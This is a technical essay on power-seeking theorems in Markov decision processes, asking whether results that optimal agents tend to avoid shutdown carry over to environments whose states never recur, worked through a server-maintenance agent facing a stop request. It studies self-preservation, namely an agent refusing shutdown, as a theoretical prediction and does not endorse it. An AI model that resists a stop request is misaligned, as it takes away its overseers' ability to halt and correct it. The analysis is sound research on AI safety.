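# Applying power-seeking theorems about recurring states to environments that never repeat

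## What the theorems prove about environments whose states recur

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent behaves when it pursues its objective perfectly. They go back to an informal argument, made by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that very different final goals call for much the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is why some people worry that a capable AI system would resist shutdown almost regardless of its objective. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have answered that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines.

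*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) replaced the informal argument with proofs. It showed that in many finite environments, an agent that cares only about the long run does best by avoiding shutdown under most of the objectives one could give it. The proofs count the situations an agent can stay in or keep returning to. The physical world hardly ever returns to an earlier state, and neither do the surroundings of a software agent that runs for months. Applying the theorems to such settings requires knowing what the proofs use recurrence for.

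### A maintenance agent and a stop request

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models with states, actions and transition probabilities, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies which action to take in each state. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and vary the reward function to learn what optimal policies have in common across reward functions.

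In a model with six states, a maintenance agent looks after a single server, and a stop request has just arrived. If the agent accepts, the server shuts down permanently. If it refuses, the request lapses and the server keeps running in configuration 1. From then on, the agent can keep the server in its current configuration or move it in one step to any of the other three.

| State | Possible next states | Can the agent stay forever? | Can it leave? |
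|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Off, configuration 1 | No | Yes |
| Configurations 1 to 4 | Any of the four configurations | Yes | Yes |
| Off | Off | Yes | No |

A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can stay forever. In the example, the four configurations and Off are all 1-cycles. Only Off is a terminal state, which is a state the agent cannot leave.

Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. Each reward is first multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent's effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or ten in this case, and rewards beyond it count for little. The farsighted limit is what optimal behaviour becomes as γ approaches 1 and the horizon grows without bound.

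In that limit only the long-run pattern of visits matters. Turner and colleagues describe it with a recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Multiplying the total discounted visits to each state by 1−γ gives shares that sum to 1, and the RSD is the limit of these shares as γ approaches 1. If the agent refuses and then holds configuration 1, the Request state gets a share of 1−γ and configuration 1 gets γ. In the limit the shares are 0 and 1, so the RSD does not record the single step at the start.

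The maintenance agent has sixteen available RSDs. Fifteen correspond to the nonempty subsets of the four configurations, since for each subset some policy cycles through its members forever and spends equal time in each. The sixteenth is staying in Off. Only the five 1-cycles can be uniquely best, because cycling through several configurations earns the mean of their rewards. For example, a policy that alternates between configurations 1 and 2 never earns more than the larger of their two rewards.

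### Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14

A policy is average-optimal if it maximises reward per step over the infinite run, meaning it produces an RSD with the highest average reward. The theorem compares two sets of RSDs by how often each contains such an RSD.

"More often" needs a definition, because there are infinitely many reward functions and no obvious way to weigh them. Turner and colleagues base theirs on orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reorderings of its values over the states. One option beats another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is better under at least half of the reorderings that don't leave the two tied.

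Now take a starting state and two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from there, D and D′. Theorem 6.13 has two conditions:

1. D contains a copy of D′. That is, one can swap some of the states in pairs so that every member of D′ turns into a member of D. This is the similarity condition.
2. No state that gets a positive share of time in D or D′ also gets one in any RSD outside the two sets that is uniquely best for some reward function.

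When both hold, most reward functions favour D over D′ on average reward. If D also has a member outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim, that most reward functions favour D′ over D, is false, which rules out an even split.

The swap depends on the second condition. Suppose the server also had a fast mode that it could enter only from configuration 1, and only for one step at a time. Alternating between configuration 1 and fast mode would be uniquely best for some reward functions. Swapping the rewards of Off and configuration 1 would then also change the value of that alternation, so the swap would no longer isolate the comparison between Off and configuration 1.

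In Corollary 6.14, D′ is a single 1-cycle and D contains all the other RSDs, which avoids the problem because no RSD is left outside the two sets. If the agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle with certainty, then for most reward functions, average-optimal policies do not end up in the 1-cycle in D′. If the agent can also reach a third 1-cycle, the reverse claim fails.

The maintenance agent meets all of these conditions. Let D′ contain only Off, and let D contain the other fifteen RSDs, so that every RSD is in one of the two sets. Swapping Off with configuration 1 turns "always off" into "always in configuration 1", which belongs to D. Configurations 2, 3 and 4 provide three more 1-cycles, and only one more is required. Since the agent can reach Off only by accepting the stop request and a configuration only by refusing it, the result also applies to that decision, and refusing is average-optimal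 for most reward functions.

### From one half to four fifths

The proof works by pairing reward functions. If a reward function makes Off strictly best, exchanging the rewards of Off and configuration 1 makes configuration 1 strictly best, so the agent should refuse. Different starting functions give different results under this exchange, so each reordering that favours accepting has its own partner that favours refusing. The theorem therefore guarantees only that at least half of the reorderings favour refusing.

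In the example, the true share is higher, at 4/5. Six different rewards can be assigned to six states in 720 ways. The reward on Request makes no difference, because the agent spends only one step there. By symmetry, each of the five 1-cycles has the highest reward among the five in 144 of these reorderings. Accepting is therefore average-optimal in 144 reorderings and refusing in the other 576.

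The count changes slightly when several states share the same reward. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, there are only six distinct reorderings. Four put the 1 on a configuration and favour refusing. One puts it on Off and favours complying. The last puts it on Request, which leaves the agent indifferent because its long-run reward is zero either way. Among the reorderings that produce a preference, the ratio is still four to one.

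Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, lay out the same count in full for a smaller case from the video game Pac-Man. The player can end up killed by a ghost, with a cherry or with an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be arranged over these endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits gets it in the other four. Swapping death with the cherry and swapping death with the apple turn each arrangement that favours death into two that favour survival. The pairing argument can be applied once for each swap because the two swaps never produce the same arrangement. Their general theorem shows that if there are n swaps whose results never coincide, each orbit contains at least n times as many reorderings favouring the larger set as favouring the smaller.

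For n options against one, the larger set therefore wins in at least n/(n+1) of the reorderings, counting ties in its favour. With four configurations against Off, this gives 4/5, as before. Turner first proposed the rule in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, which also considers shutdown with more than one form. If the agent can end in 51 ways by surviving and in 2 by dying, the 2 fit into the 51 twenty-five times with one left over, so the rule gives a bound of 25/26. He conjectured that the right bound is 51/53, which is what direct counting gives for 53 distinct rewards on 53 separate 1-cycles.

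Turner then applied the rule to the real world, where an agent that survives can do trillions of things and an agent that has shut down can do very little. He concluded that nearly all reorderings would make survival optimal. The calculation is correct if each of those trillions of things counts in the same way as the four configurations, as a state in which the agent can remain. A finite model with 1-cycles includes such states by definition. An environment that never repeats has none, so applying the rule there requires specifying what to count instead.

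### Why the limit γ = 1

An agent with a shorter horizon gives a different answer to the same stop request. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the next states, Off and configuration 1, and each is the better one half the time. For general γ, refusing is better when

R(Off) < (1−γ) · R(configuration 1) + γ · (highest reward among the four configurations).

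The highest of four such numbers averages 4/5, so the probability that refusing is optimal is 0.5 + 0.3γ. This is 65% at γ = 0.5 and 77% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 80% only as γ approaches 1. The other three configurations make refusing more likely to be optimal only to the extent that the agent values rewards from later steps, when it could have reached them.

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate, but it compares every state along each path. The maintenance agent meets its conditions because "refuse and stay in configuration 1" matches "accept and stay off" step for step. If refusing led first to a restart state that the agent could not stay in, no path after refusal would settle down as quickly as the path to Off. The proposition would then no longer apply, even though the RSDs would be unchanged. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries needed for all discount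 rates hard to satisfy, and they turn to the limit because it removes such differences in timing.

The limit also ignores things a designer might care about. For example, a policy that leaves the server in a poor configuration for a million steps and then moves it to the best one is still average-optimal. The paper leaves open how the share of reward functions that make an action average-optimal relates to the share that make it optimal at a discount rate close to but below 1.

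### What POWER adds

So far nothing has been said about power. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals. The POWER of a state is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best reward obtainable from it, rescaled and without the reward of the state itself:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

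where V* is the total discounted reward of an optimal policy that starts in s. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward over which the agent has no control, since it is already there. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

With the random rewards used above, Off has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate, because its only possible future has an average reward of 1/2. Each configuration has a POWER of 4/5, because the agent can move to the best of the four in one step. This 4/5 is an amount of reward, and it equals the share of reward functions that favour refusing only because the rewards are uniform. At Request, where all five 1-cycles are still open, POWER in the farsighted limit is 5/6. Both answers to the stop request therefore lower the agent's POWER, but refusing lowers it less. As the paper defines it, an action seeks power only relative to another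 action.

Showing that an action leads to more POWER does not show that it is optimal for most objectives, although the two agree here. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is more likely to be optimal, by 2/3 to 1/3. The higher-POWER state gives access to everything the other state offers in the long run, but for most reward functions going there is a detour. POWER depends on the mean of what an agent could obtain, and a few very good possibilities can raise that mean without changing which action is usually optimal.

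### Where agents end up, and how they get there

Corollary 6.14 holds for any 1-cycle, not just shutdown, so it also applies to configuration 1. In 4/5 of the reorderings, the average-optimal agent does not end up there. But refusing the stop request is also average-optimal in 4/5 of the reorderings, and every agent that refuses passes through configuration 1. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room, which will tend not to idle forever on one particular spot but may still cross that spot at any time.

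Off is different because it is terminal. An agent that enters Off stays there, so an agent that ends up elsewhere can never have entered it. This inference depends on Off being terminal, and it fails for any form of shutdown that somebody can reverse.

Suppose the agent could refuse shutdown and still switch the server off for good later, from any configuration. The number of end points would not change, and Off would still be best in 1/5 of the reorderings. But refusing would be average-optimal for every reward function, including those that favour Off, because delaying the shutdown doesn't lower the long-run average reward. We could then infer very little from a refusal about where the agent would end up. To draw conclusions about a single action, Turner and colleagues look for a fork, meaning two actions that lead to non-overlapping sets of RSDs, one of which contains a copy of the other.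 They think such forks are reasonably common wherever some actions are irreversible.

### The scope that the authors claim

The results cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, where the agent sees the full state at every step. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to meet. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise, and they conjecture that at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also state that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Turner has since become more sceptical. In May 2023 he added a note to his post on the n/(n+1) rule, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

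"Most" in the theorems means most reorderings of a reward function, counted equally, but designers do not choose reward functions at random. Someone who wants the maintenance agent to comply with stop requests can give Off the highest reward. The agent will then accept, which is consistent with the theorems because this is one of the 144 cases. The authors grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one of the reorderings without bad incentives. That is plausible for complicated tasks, but counting reorderings does not establish it, because it depends on how people write objectives.

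More basically, the theorem requires finitely many states. An infinite run must then visit at least one state infinitely often, so there is always some set of states where the agent spends its time in the long run. Each RSD in the theorem describes such a set. If each state occurs at most once, the long-run share of time in any single state is zero under every policy, so there are no RSDs to compare.

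## Describing the environment and testing whether its states recur

Applying the theorems starts with defining the states and the agent's actions, then checking whether any policy brings the agent back to a state it has already been in. A state is recurrent under a policy if the agent, having left it, returns with probability 1. Whether states recur is obvious in the six-state server model, but for a real server it can depend on a detail such as whether the state includes the date.

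### Finite models always have recurrent states

Turner and colleagues consider policies that prescribe the same action at every visit to a state. Fixing such a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. From any starting state, a finite chain can reach at least one closed group, meaning a set of states that the chain cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. This is because each move that the chain cannot reverse reduces the number of states it can still reach, so only finitely many such moves are possible.

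The path to a closed group takes at most N−1 steps and has some positive probability. Let p be the smallest such probability over all starting states. After k(N−1) steps, the chance that the run is still outside every closed group is at most (1−p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once inside a closed group, the run visits every state in it again and again. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025), a paper on learning in MDPs, makes the same distinction between states that a run visits infinitely often and those it visits only finitely often. In the server model, a run visits Request only finitely often under every policy.

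An environment that never repeats an exact state must therefore have infinitely many states or a run that ends. Having infinitely many states does not rule out repetition. A queue with no maximum length has infinitely many states, but it keeps returning to empty if jobs arrive more slowly than the server finishes them.

A finite model can also have so many states that recurrence has no practical meaning. A memory of 300 bits has about 2×10^90 possible contents. A counter that uses all 300 bits returns to its starting value after that many steps, which at a billion steps a second takes about 6×10^73 years. The same memory left untouched repeats its state at every step, so the number of states only limits how long a run can go without repeating.

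*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a language model with a limited context window (the text it can take into account at once) as a finite Markov chain. Each new token, or word fragment, lengthens the text until the window is full, and then the oldest token drops out. The chain has a stationary distribution, but takes more steps to approach it when the window is larger. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates about T^K states for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, or about T·b^(K−1) if only b tokens can plausibly follow any given one. With T = 50,000, K = 100,000 and b = 10, the first estimate has about 470,000 digits and the second about 100,000.

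The remaining case is a finite model with a last step. Suppose the maintenance agent has a contract for 1,000 steps and the state includes a step counter. No running state repeats before the contract ends, but an MDP has no built-in end, so the modeller must decide what follows step 1,000. If the run stays in its final state forever, the four configurations at step 1,000 become 1-cycles, and together with Off they give the same 4/5 as before. However, average reward then depends only on the final configuration, not on what the agent did during the contract. If the modeller instead sends every run, including one that was shut down early, to a single End state, there is only one RSD, so average reward cannot rank the policies.

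### What adding a clock does to the server

A state recurs only when all its parts repeat at the same time, so a single part that never repeats makes the whole state non-recurrent. The most common such part is a clock. If traffic or software changes over time, the present configuration alone doesn't determine the probabilities of what happens next, and adding the time to the state makes the model Markov again.

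Suppose each step lasts an hour and the state includes the hour of the year, of which there are 8,760. The agent can still choose any configuration at each step. There are now 35,040 running states, each of which can recur once a year, but none is a 1-cycle. The result depends on whether the Off state also includes the hour of the year.

If it doesn't, Off is the only 1-cycle, so there is no other 1-cycle to compare it with under Corollary 6.14. Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply either, because a swap can turn "always off" only into "always in one state", which no running policy achieves. The conclusion itself can also be false. For example, if three quarters of the states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, all four configurations will have a reward of 0 in about one hour out of 256, so even the best running policy misses the reward for about 34 hours a year. Off then beats every running policy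 whenever its own reward is 1, which happens in three quarters of the reorderings. Accepting the stop request is optimal in nearly all of those.

The result is different when rewards are drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The best running policy earns the highest of four rewards each hour, which averages 4/5, so refusing is still optimal with probability 4/5. But "most reward functions" in Turner's sense requires a majority in every orbit, and in some orbits here, accepting is optimal for most of the reward functions.

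If Off includes the date, "always off" also becomes a yearly cycle. Swapping each hour of Off with the same hour of configuration 1 turns "always off" into "always in configuration 1", so Theorem 6.13 applies again. With random rewards, refusing is then almost always optimal, because the average reward over a year is close to 1/2 for being off and close to 4/5 for the best running policy.

A clock that counts hours since installation never returns to an earlier reading, so a state that includes the reading cannot recur. If the Off state omits the reading, it is the only recurrent state in the model; otherwise, the model has no recurrent states.

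### Records, growth, learning and wear

A record that gets longer at every step has the same effect as that clock. The extreme case is to use the full history as the state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, notes that this always gives a Markov model, though often one too large to use. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, likewise calls the full history sufficient but not very useful, and looks for shorter summaries that predict equally well. For example, the board position is enough for chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and the locations of objects at two consecutive times are enough in classical physics.

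Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing the MDP with a history process, which assigns probabilities to the next observation given everything before it. A history can never occur twice in one run, because every step lengthens it. This is true even if the environment is a pendulum that keeps returning to the same position and velocity, so it doesn't show whether the environment's own states recur. They also argue that a reader cannot return to the state they were in before reading a sentence. This argument does concern the environment, because the reader's brain retains a record of the sentence whether or not a modeller includes one.

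Growth can prevent states from recurring even when the environment keeps no record of its past. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a controller that holds the water in a tank near a target level with a robot that should travel as far as possible. The water level settles into a stable pattern, while the distance is meant to keep growing. In another example, a gambler's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% with each coin toss. The wealth goes up and down but never takes the same value twice, because no combination of the factors 3/2 and 3/5 multiplies to exactly 1.

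Other agents that learn also change the environment, since the same action may get a different response next month. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns drivers to passengers. Each assignment moves a driver, which changes the matches possible next. They also count changing goals among the sources of nonstationarity. Turner's framework has a fixed reward function, so changes in priorities have to be included in the state, as do the internal parameters of learning agents. If those parameters are stored with limited precision, the model is finite, and its states may start to repeat if the learning settles down.

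The training objective needs checking as well as recurrence. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers retrain it on users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Code, libraries and users' preferences keep changing around it. But its training objective counts only the reward for the current suggestion, so the farsighted limit would not describe what it is trained to do even if its surroundings did repeat.

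A physically irreversible change can still end in a recurrent state. A worn-out disk never becomes new again, but once it has failed it stays failed, and that failed state is recurrent. Off is irreversible in the same way. Irreversible change prevents recurrence only while it continues. In the forum exchange *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, one participant argued that no action in the real world is recoverable, and another replied that some are approximately recoverable. Approximate recovery may be enough for a learning algorithm, but an RSD measures time spent in exact states, so a near-return counts as a return only if the modeller merges the two states.

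### Poincaré recurrence

In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system with limited energy and space will, from almost any starting point, come back arbitrarily close to where it began. In the physical world, this recurrence takes far too long to matter. Suppose 100 gas molecules all start in the left half of a box, and a billion times a second each molecule lands in either half with equal probability. On average, they will all be on the left again after 2^100 rearrangements, or about 40 trillion years. That is roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe, and each additional molecule doubles the wait.

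Such a return could affect a decision only if the agent's effective horizon were about as long as the time until the return. The agent also could not learn anything from the return, because its memory would be back in its earlier condition too. A server that exchanges heat and data with its surroundings is also not an isolated system.

### A large world seen by a small agent

An agent rarely sees the whole state, so it can't reliably tell from experience whether states recur. Suppose the traffic on the server is either light or heavy and switches with a probability of 1% each hour. Configuration 1 works well under light traffic and badly under heavy traffic. The full model is stationary and keeps returning to the same eight running states. An agent that cannot see the traffic finds that configuration 1 works for about 100 hours and then stops working, as if the rules had changed. The survey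 *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes the same effect for hidden states in general.

Continual learning researchers expect this to be normal. They start from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), that many environments are orders of magnitude larger than the agent acting in them. Bowling and Elelimy conclude that the world will look unpredictably nonstationary to any such agent. Behdin and colleagues infer that an agent still receiving rewards after deployment should never stop learning.

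Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a theorem in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern can carry out computations inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. They prove that such an agent faces a partly observable MDP with infinitely many states, however large its capacity. The number of states is infinite because they assume the environment can run any program, which requires unlimited memory. The theorem therefore explains how an agent can always be smaller than its world, but it cannot establish that the physical world has infinitely many states.

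*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that larger models will converge on the same picture of what generates their data. If that is right, a larger maintenance agent might work out that traffic has two levels and stop mistaking a switch between them for a change in the rules. The underlying states would recur in the same way for the larger agent as for the smaller one.

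The opposite mistake is to assume that the state recurs because the observations do. An agent that sees only a status page may get the same page every day while a log file grows in the background, so the state does not repeat.

### Is the choice of states subjective?

If the date or a log file can change the result, a modeller might be able to get any result by choosing the states. A commenter called Ofer raised this objection with the example of a student who writes down every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, the model becomes a tree whose branches never rejoin, and the differences in POWER disappear.

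Turner replied in 2021 with a post, *MDPs are not subjective*. He argued that the agent's design and the dynamics of its task together determine the model. The designers choose the agent's inputs, such as camera images or game screens, and its possible outputs. If the next input depends only on the current input and the latest action, the inputs are the states, the outputs are the actions, and the environment determines the transition probabilities.

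Turner's example is again Pac-Man, this time facing a red ghost, where most reward functions favour survival at discount rates near 1. He accepts that if game over were really "5 googolplex" different states that merely look alike, as a critic could claim, optimal policies would tend to die at once, because dying would offer more choices. But he calls the claim false, and testable, because it implies that the agent's inputs can distinguish all these variants. The original arcade screen supports him, since its 224 by 288 pixels, even with 256 colours per pixel, allow only about 10^155,000 different pictures, far fewer than a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

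In a comment on the forum version, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Adam Shimi agreed that the interface determines the model but argued that choosing the interface is subjective. One could give Pac-Man three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and surviving forever. Capture and survival would then have one end state each, so avoiding the ghost would no longer count as power-seeking. Shimi thought that the need for good performance rules out such a crude model, and the need for simplicity rules out models with huge numbers of redundant states. He expected the reasonable models in between to give mostly the same results about power-seeking.

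Turner answered that the interface of an agent someone builds is a matter of fact. To predict the behaviour of future agents, he would consider the interfaces they might have, assign a distribution of reward functions to each and see what the theory implies. He found it plausible that the choice of interface would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would.

Turner's argument is stronger for an existing agent with a simple interface, but the server with a yearly calendar shows that the choice can matter. An agent that has been shut down receives no input, so on a natural reading of Turner's rule, Off is a single state without a date, and the theorem fails in that version. His rule also requires the current input to contain everything relevant to the next one, which is not the case when an agent works with files it has not opened or with other people's systems. Someone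 must then decide which hidden facts to include, and the interface alone does not determine the answer.

### A checklist for software agents

| Part of the state | What to check | Does it return to an earlier value? |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Timestamps, running totals, how the agent shortens old text | It can, because the window is finite, but a timestamp can prevent it |
| Files | Logs, backups, automatic deletion of old entries | Yes, if the agent or the system removes every trace of a change |
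| Version history | Whether entries follow every step or only changes, and who can delete them | Usually not after a change, because undoing it normally adds another entry |
| Outside services | Sent messages, payments, other users, software updates | Rarely, and the agent often cannot check |

One should also check whether each part that does not return keeps changing after shutdown, because this decided the result for the server with a calendar. What makes a record grow matters too. If the version history gains an entry only when the configuration changes, the agent can stay in configuration 1 with the same history forever, so that state is a 1-cycle. But if the server writes a log entry every hour, even an agent that changes nothing never returns to an earlier state.

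## Choosing a measure of long-run reward when no state recurs

Suppose the maintenance agent's state includes the number of hours since installation, so no running state recurs. The theorem compares policies by their RSDs, but with this clock the RSDs no longer distinguish one running policy from another.

### What happens to the recurrent state distributions

An RSD is the limit of the discounted visits to each state, multiplied by 1−γ, as γ approaches 1. A state that the agent visits only once, after t steps, gets a share of (1−γ)γ^t, which is never more than 1−γ. At γ = 0.9, the Request state gets 0.1, the first running hour 0.09 and the second 0.081. At γ = 0.999, each gets about 0.001. The shares still add to 1, but they spread over more and more hours, and in the limit every share is 0. All policies that keep the server running forever therefore have the same RSD, a list of zeros, whether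 they pick the best configuration each hour or the worst.

In a finite model, average reward is the sum of each state's share times its reward. When no running state recurs, each has a share of 0, so the sum is 0 even if every running state has a reward of 1 and the agent earns 1 per hour. If Off is a single state that doesn't record the hour, it keeps a share of 1, and the calculation wrongly makes accepting the stop request optimal whenever Off has a positive reward. If Off also counts the hours, its RSD is all zeros too, so the similarity condition holds trivially and the options tie under every reward function.

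Average reward can still exist when no state recurs. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that picks the best configuration every hour earns an average of 4/5 per hour in the long run, with probability 1. But the proof relies on counting and swapping long-run states, and here there are none.

### Averages that never settle

Some reward functions have no long-run average either. Suppose that, whichever configuration the agent chooses, the server runs well in hour 1, badly in hours 2 and 3, well in hours 4 to 7, and so on, with each spell twice as long as the one before. A good hour has a reward of 1 and a bad hour 0. The average so far is 1/3 at the end of every bad spell, but approaches 2/3 at the ends of successive good spells, so it never converges. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses this sequence to show that an average need not exist.

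If Off has a reward of 1/2 every hour, whether the agent should accept the stop request depends on the convention used to define long-run average reward. Running averages 1/3 if we use the lowest value to which the average keeps returning, so the agent should accept, but 2/3 if we use the highest, so it should refuse. Letting γ approach 1 doesn't settle the choice, because the discounted reward from running, multiplied by 1−γ, keeps swinging between about 0.497 and 0.503. The better answer therefore changes roughly every time the effective horizon doubles.

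### An agent that waits forever

In other environments every policy has a well-defined average, but no policy is optimal. Suppose the agent has to move the server permanently to new software and earns nothing until it does. The software keeps improving, so a move at step n earns 1−1/n per step from then on.

Seen from the start, moving at step n is worth γ^n(1−1/n)/(1−γ). Moving at step n and at step n+1 are equally good when

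1 − 1/n = γ · (1 − 1/(n+1)), which gives γ = 1 − 1/n².

At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie as the best time to move, and at γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 do. The best time gets later without limit as γ approaches 1, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. Average reward has the same problem, because moving at step n earns an average of 1−1/n, and moving one step later always earns more. No policy is average-optimal, so one cannot ask what average-optimal policies tend to do.

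Hutter gives a version in which the agent collects a single payment instead of a permanent income, under the motto that immortal agents are lazy. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, discuss a milder case from Martin Puterman's textbook. An agent on an endless line of states can stay in state i for a reward of 1−1/i per step or move to the next state for no reward. No policy that always does the same thing in the same state reaches an average of 1. An agent with a memory can stay i times in state i and then move on, which would be impossible if staying were permanent. Its rewards run 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on, and their average approaches 1.

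None of this can happen in a finite MDP. Blackwell proved in 1962 that a finite MDP always has a policy that stays optimal for all discount rates close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The discounted values of a fixed policy solve a finite system of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount rates. Since there are finitely many policies and states, no two policies swap rank once γ is close enough to 1. In the software example, neighbouring moving times swap rank at γ = 0.75, 0.889, 0.9375 and so on, and infinitely many of these points lie arbitrarily close to 1.

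Even in a finite model, optimal policies may keep changing until the horizon is extremely long. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that with random transitions, the necessary horizon, 1/(1−γ), can be of the order of 2^(n/3) steps for n states, or about 10^30 steps for 300 states. If the transitions are deterministic and an average-optimal policy is enough, the paper cites a much lower bound of 8Wn³ for whole-number rewards of size up to W. For the original six-state server with rewards of 0 and 1, this guarantees that a horizon of 1,728 steps is long enough. For the version with a yearly calendar, the guaranteed horizon is about 39 billion years, though the true threshold may be far lower.

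### Cycles beyond the effective horizon

A finite model can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still be of little use for understanding an agent with a realistic discount rate. At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 steps. A cycle that starts a million steps away has a weight of 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4×10^−44. For the cycle to count half as much as one that starts now, γ would have to be about 0.9999993.

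This gives a test of whether recurrence matters. If two models are identical for the first H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy's discounted value, multiplied by 1−γ, differs between them by at most γ^H. The server with a yearly calendar and the server with an endless hour counter are identical for 8,760 hours. At γ = 0.99 per hour, the bound is about 6×10^−39, so the choices in the two models could differ only if the reward function makes accepting and refusing almost exactly equal. Yet if Off includes the time, Theorem 6.13 applies to the calendar and has no content for the counter. At γ = 0.9999 per hour, the bound is 0.42, and what happens after the first year can change the decision.

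The length of a step matters as much as γ. A software agent that acts once a second with γ = 0.9999 has an effective horizon of less than three hours. If the agent acts once a day, the same γ gives it a horizon of 27 years.

### Why POWER alone does not predict the choice

POWER requires no recurrent states at any γ below 1, so one could calculate the POWER of the states that each action leads to and predict that the agent will choose the action that leads to more POWER. In a 2021 forum discussion of the paper by Turner and colleagues, a commenter gave a counterexample to this prediction, in which a car is in a one-way street. The street can be modelled as five states in a row, and the car can stay in any of them forever or move on to the next. The last state is equivalent to shutdown.

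| Position | POWER in the farsighted limit | Share of reorderings that favour moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | Cannot move on |

The POWER values assume independent random rewards between 0 and 1, and the shares assume five different rewards. Staying keeps the most POWER, since the car can always move on later. But staying in the first position forever is best only if that position has the highest reward of the five. The commenter accepted that the paper's main claim might not cover this environment, and wanted to know which condition the environment violated.

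Turner first replied that the example supported his point, because most average-optimal policies still stop before the last state. They do so in 4/5 of the reorderings. When the commenter pressed him about individual actions, he said the example lacked a necessary condition, a fork in the street, because a car that stays for now can still reach every cycle it could reach by moving on. Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this better, and said the example showed that power-seeking and the probability of being optimal can diverge.

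In an environment that never repeats, the agent can't return to an earlier state whatever it does, because each hour passes only once. A drop in POWER from one hour to the next is therefore not evidence about its motives. A stop request still gives the agent a choice, since an agent that accepts can never reach another running state. We still need a way to compare the two options without recurrent state distributions (RSDs).

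### Discounting with a stated γ

The simplest substitute is to fix γ below 1 and report its value. If the agent has finitely many actions in each state and rewards are bounded, an optimal policy exists even with infinitely many states. Both requirements matter. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) describes a choice among infinitely many gambles with ever larger prizes, in which the expected payoff approaches a limit that no gamble reaches.

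For the server with an hour counter, let all rewards again be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let Off be a single state. The best of the four configurations still averages 4/5 in every hour after the first, so refusing is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.3γ, the same as for the server without a clock, even though no running state recurs. If Off also has an hour counter, its high and low rewards average out over time, and the probability rises from 65% to about 74% at γ = 0.5 and from 77% to more than 99.9% at γ = 0.9.

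These are probabilities under one distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues' "most reward functions" refers to a share of reorderings, and a function on infinitely many states can have infinitely many reorderings, so "at least half" has no clear meaning. Stating γ at least lets readers check other results that need a minimum discount rate, such as the one Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár derived for trained agents.

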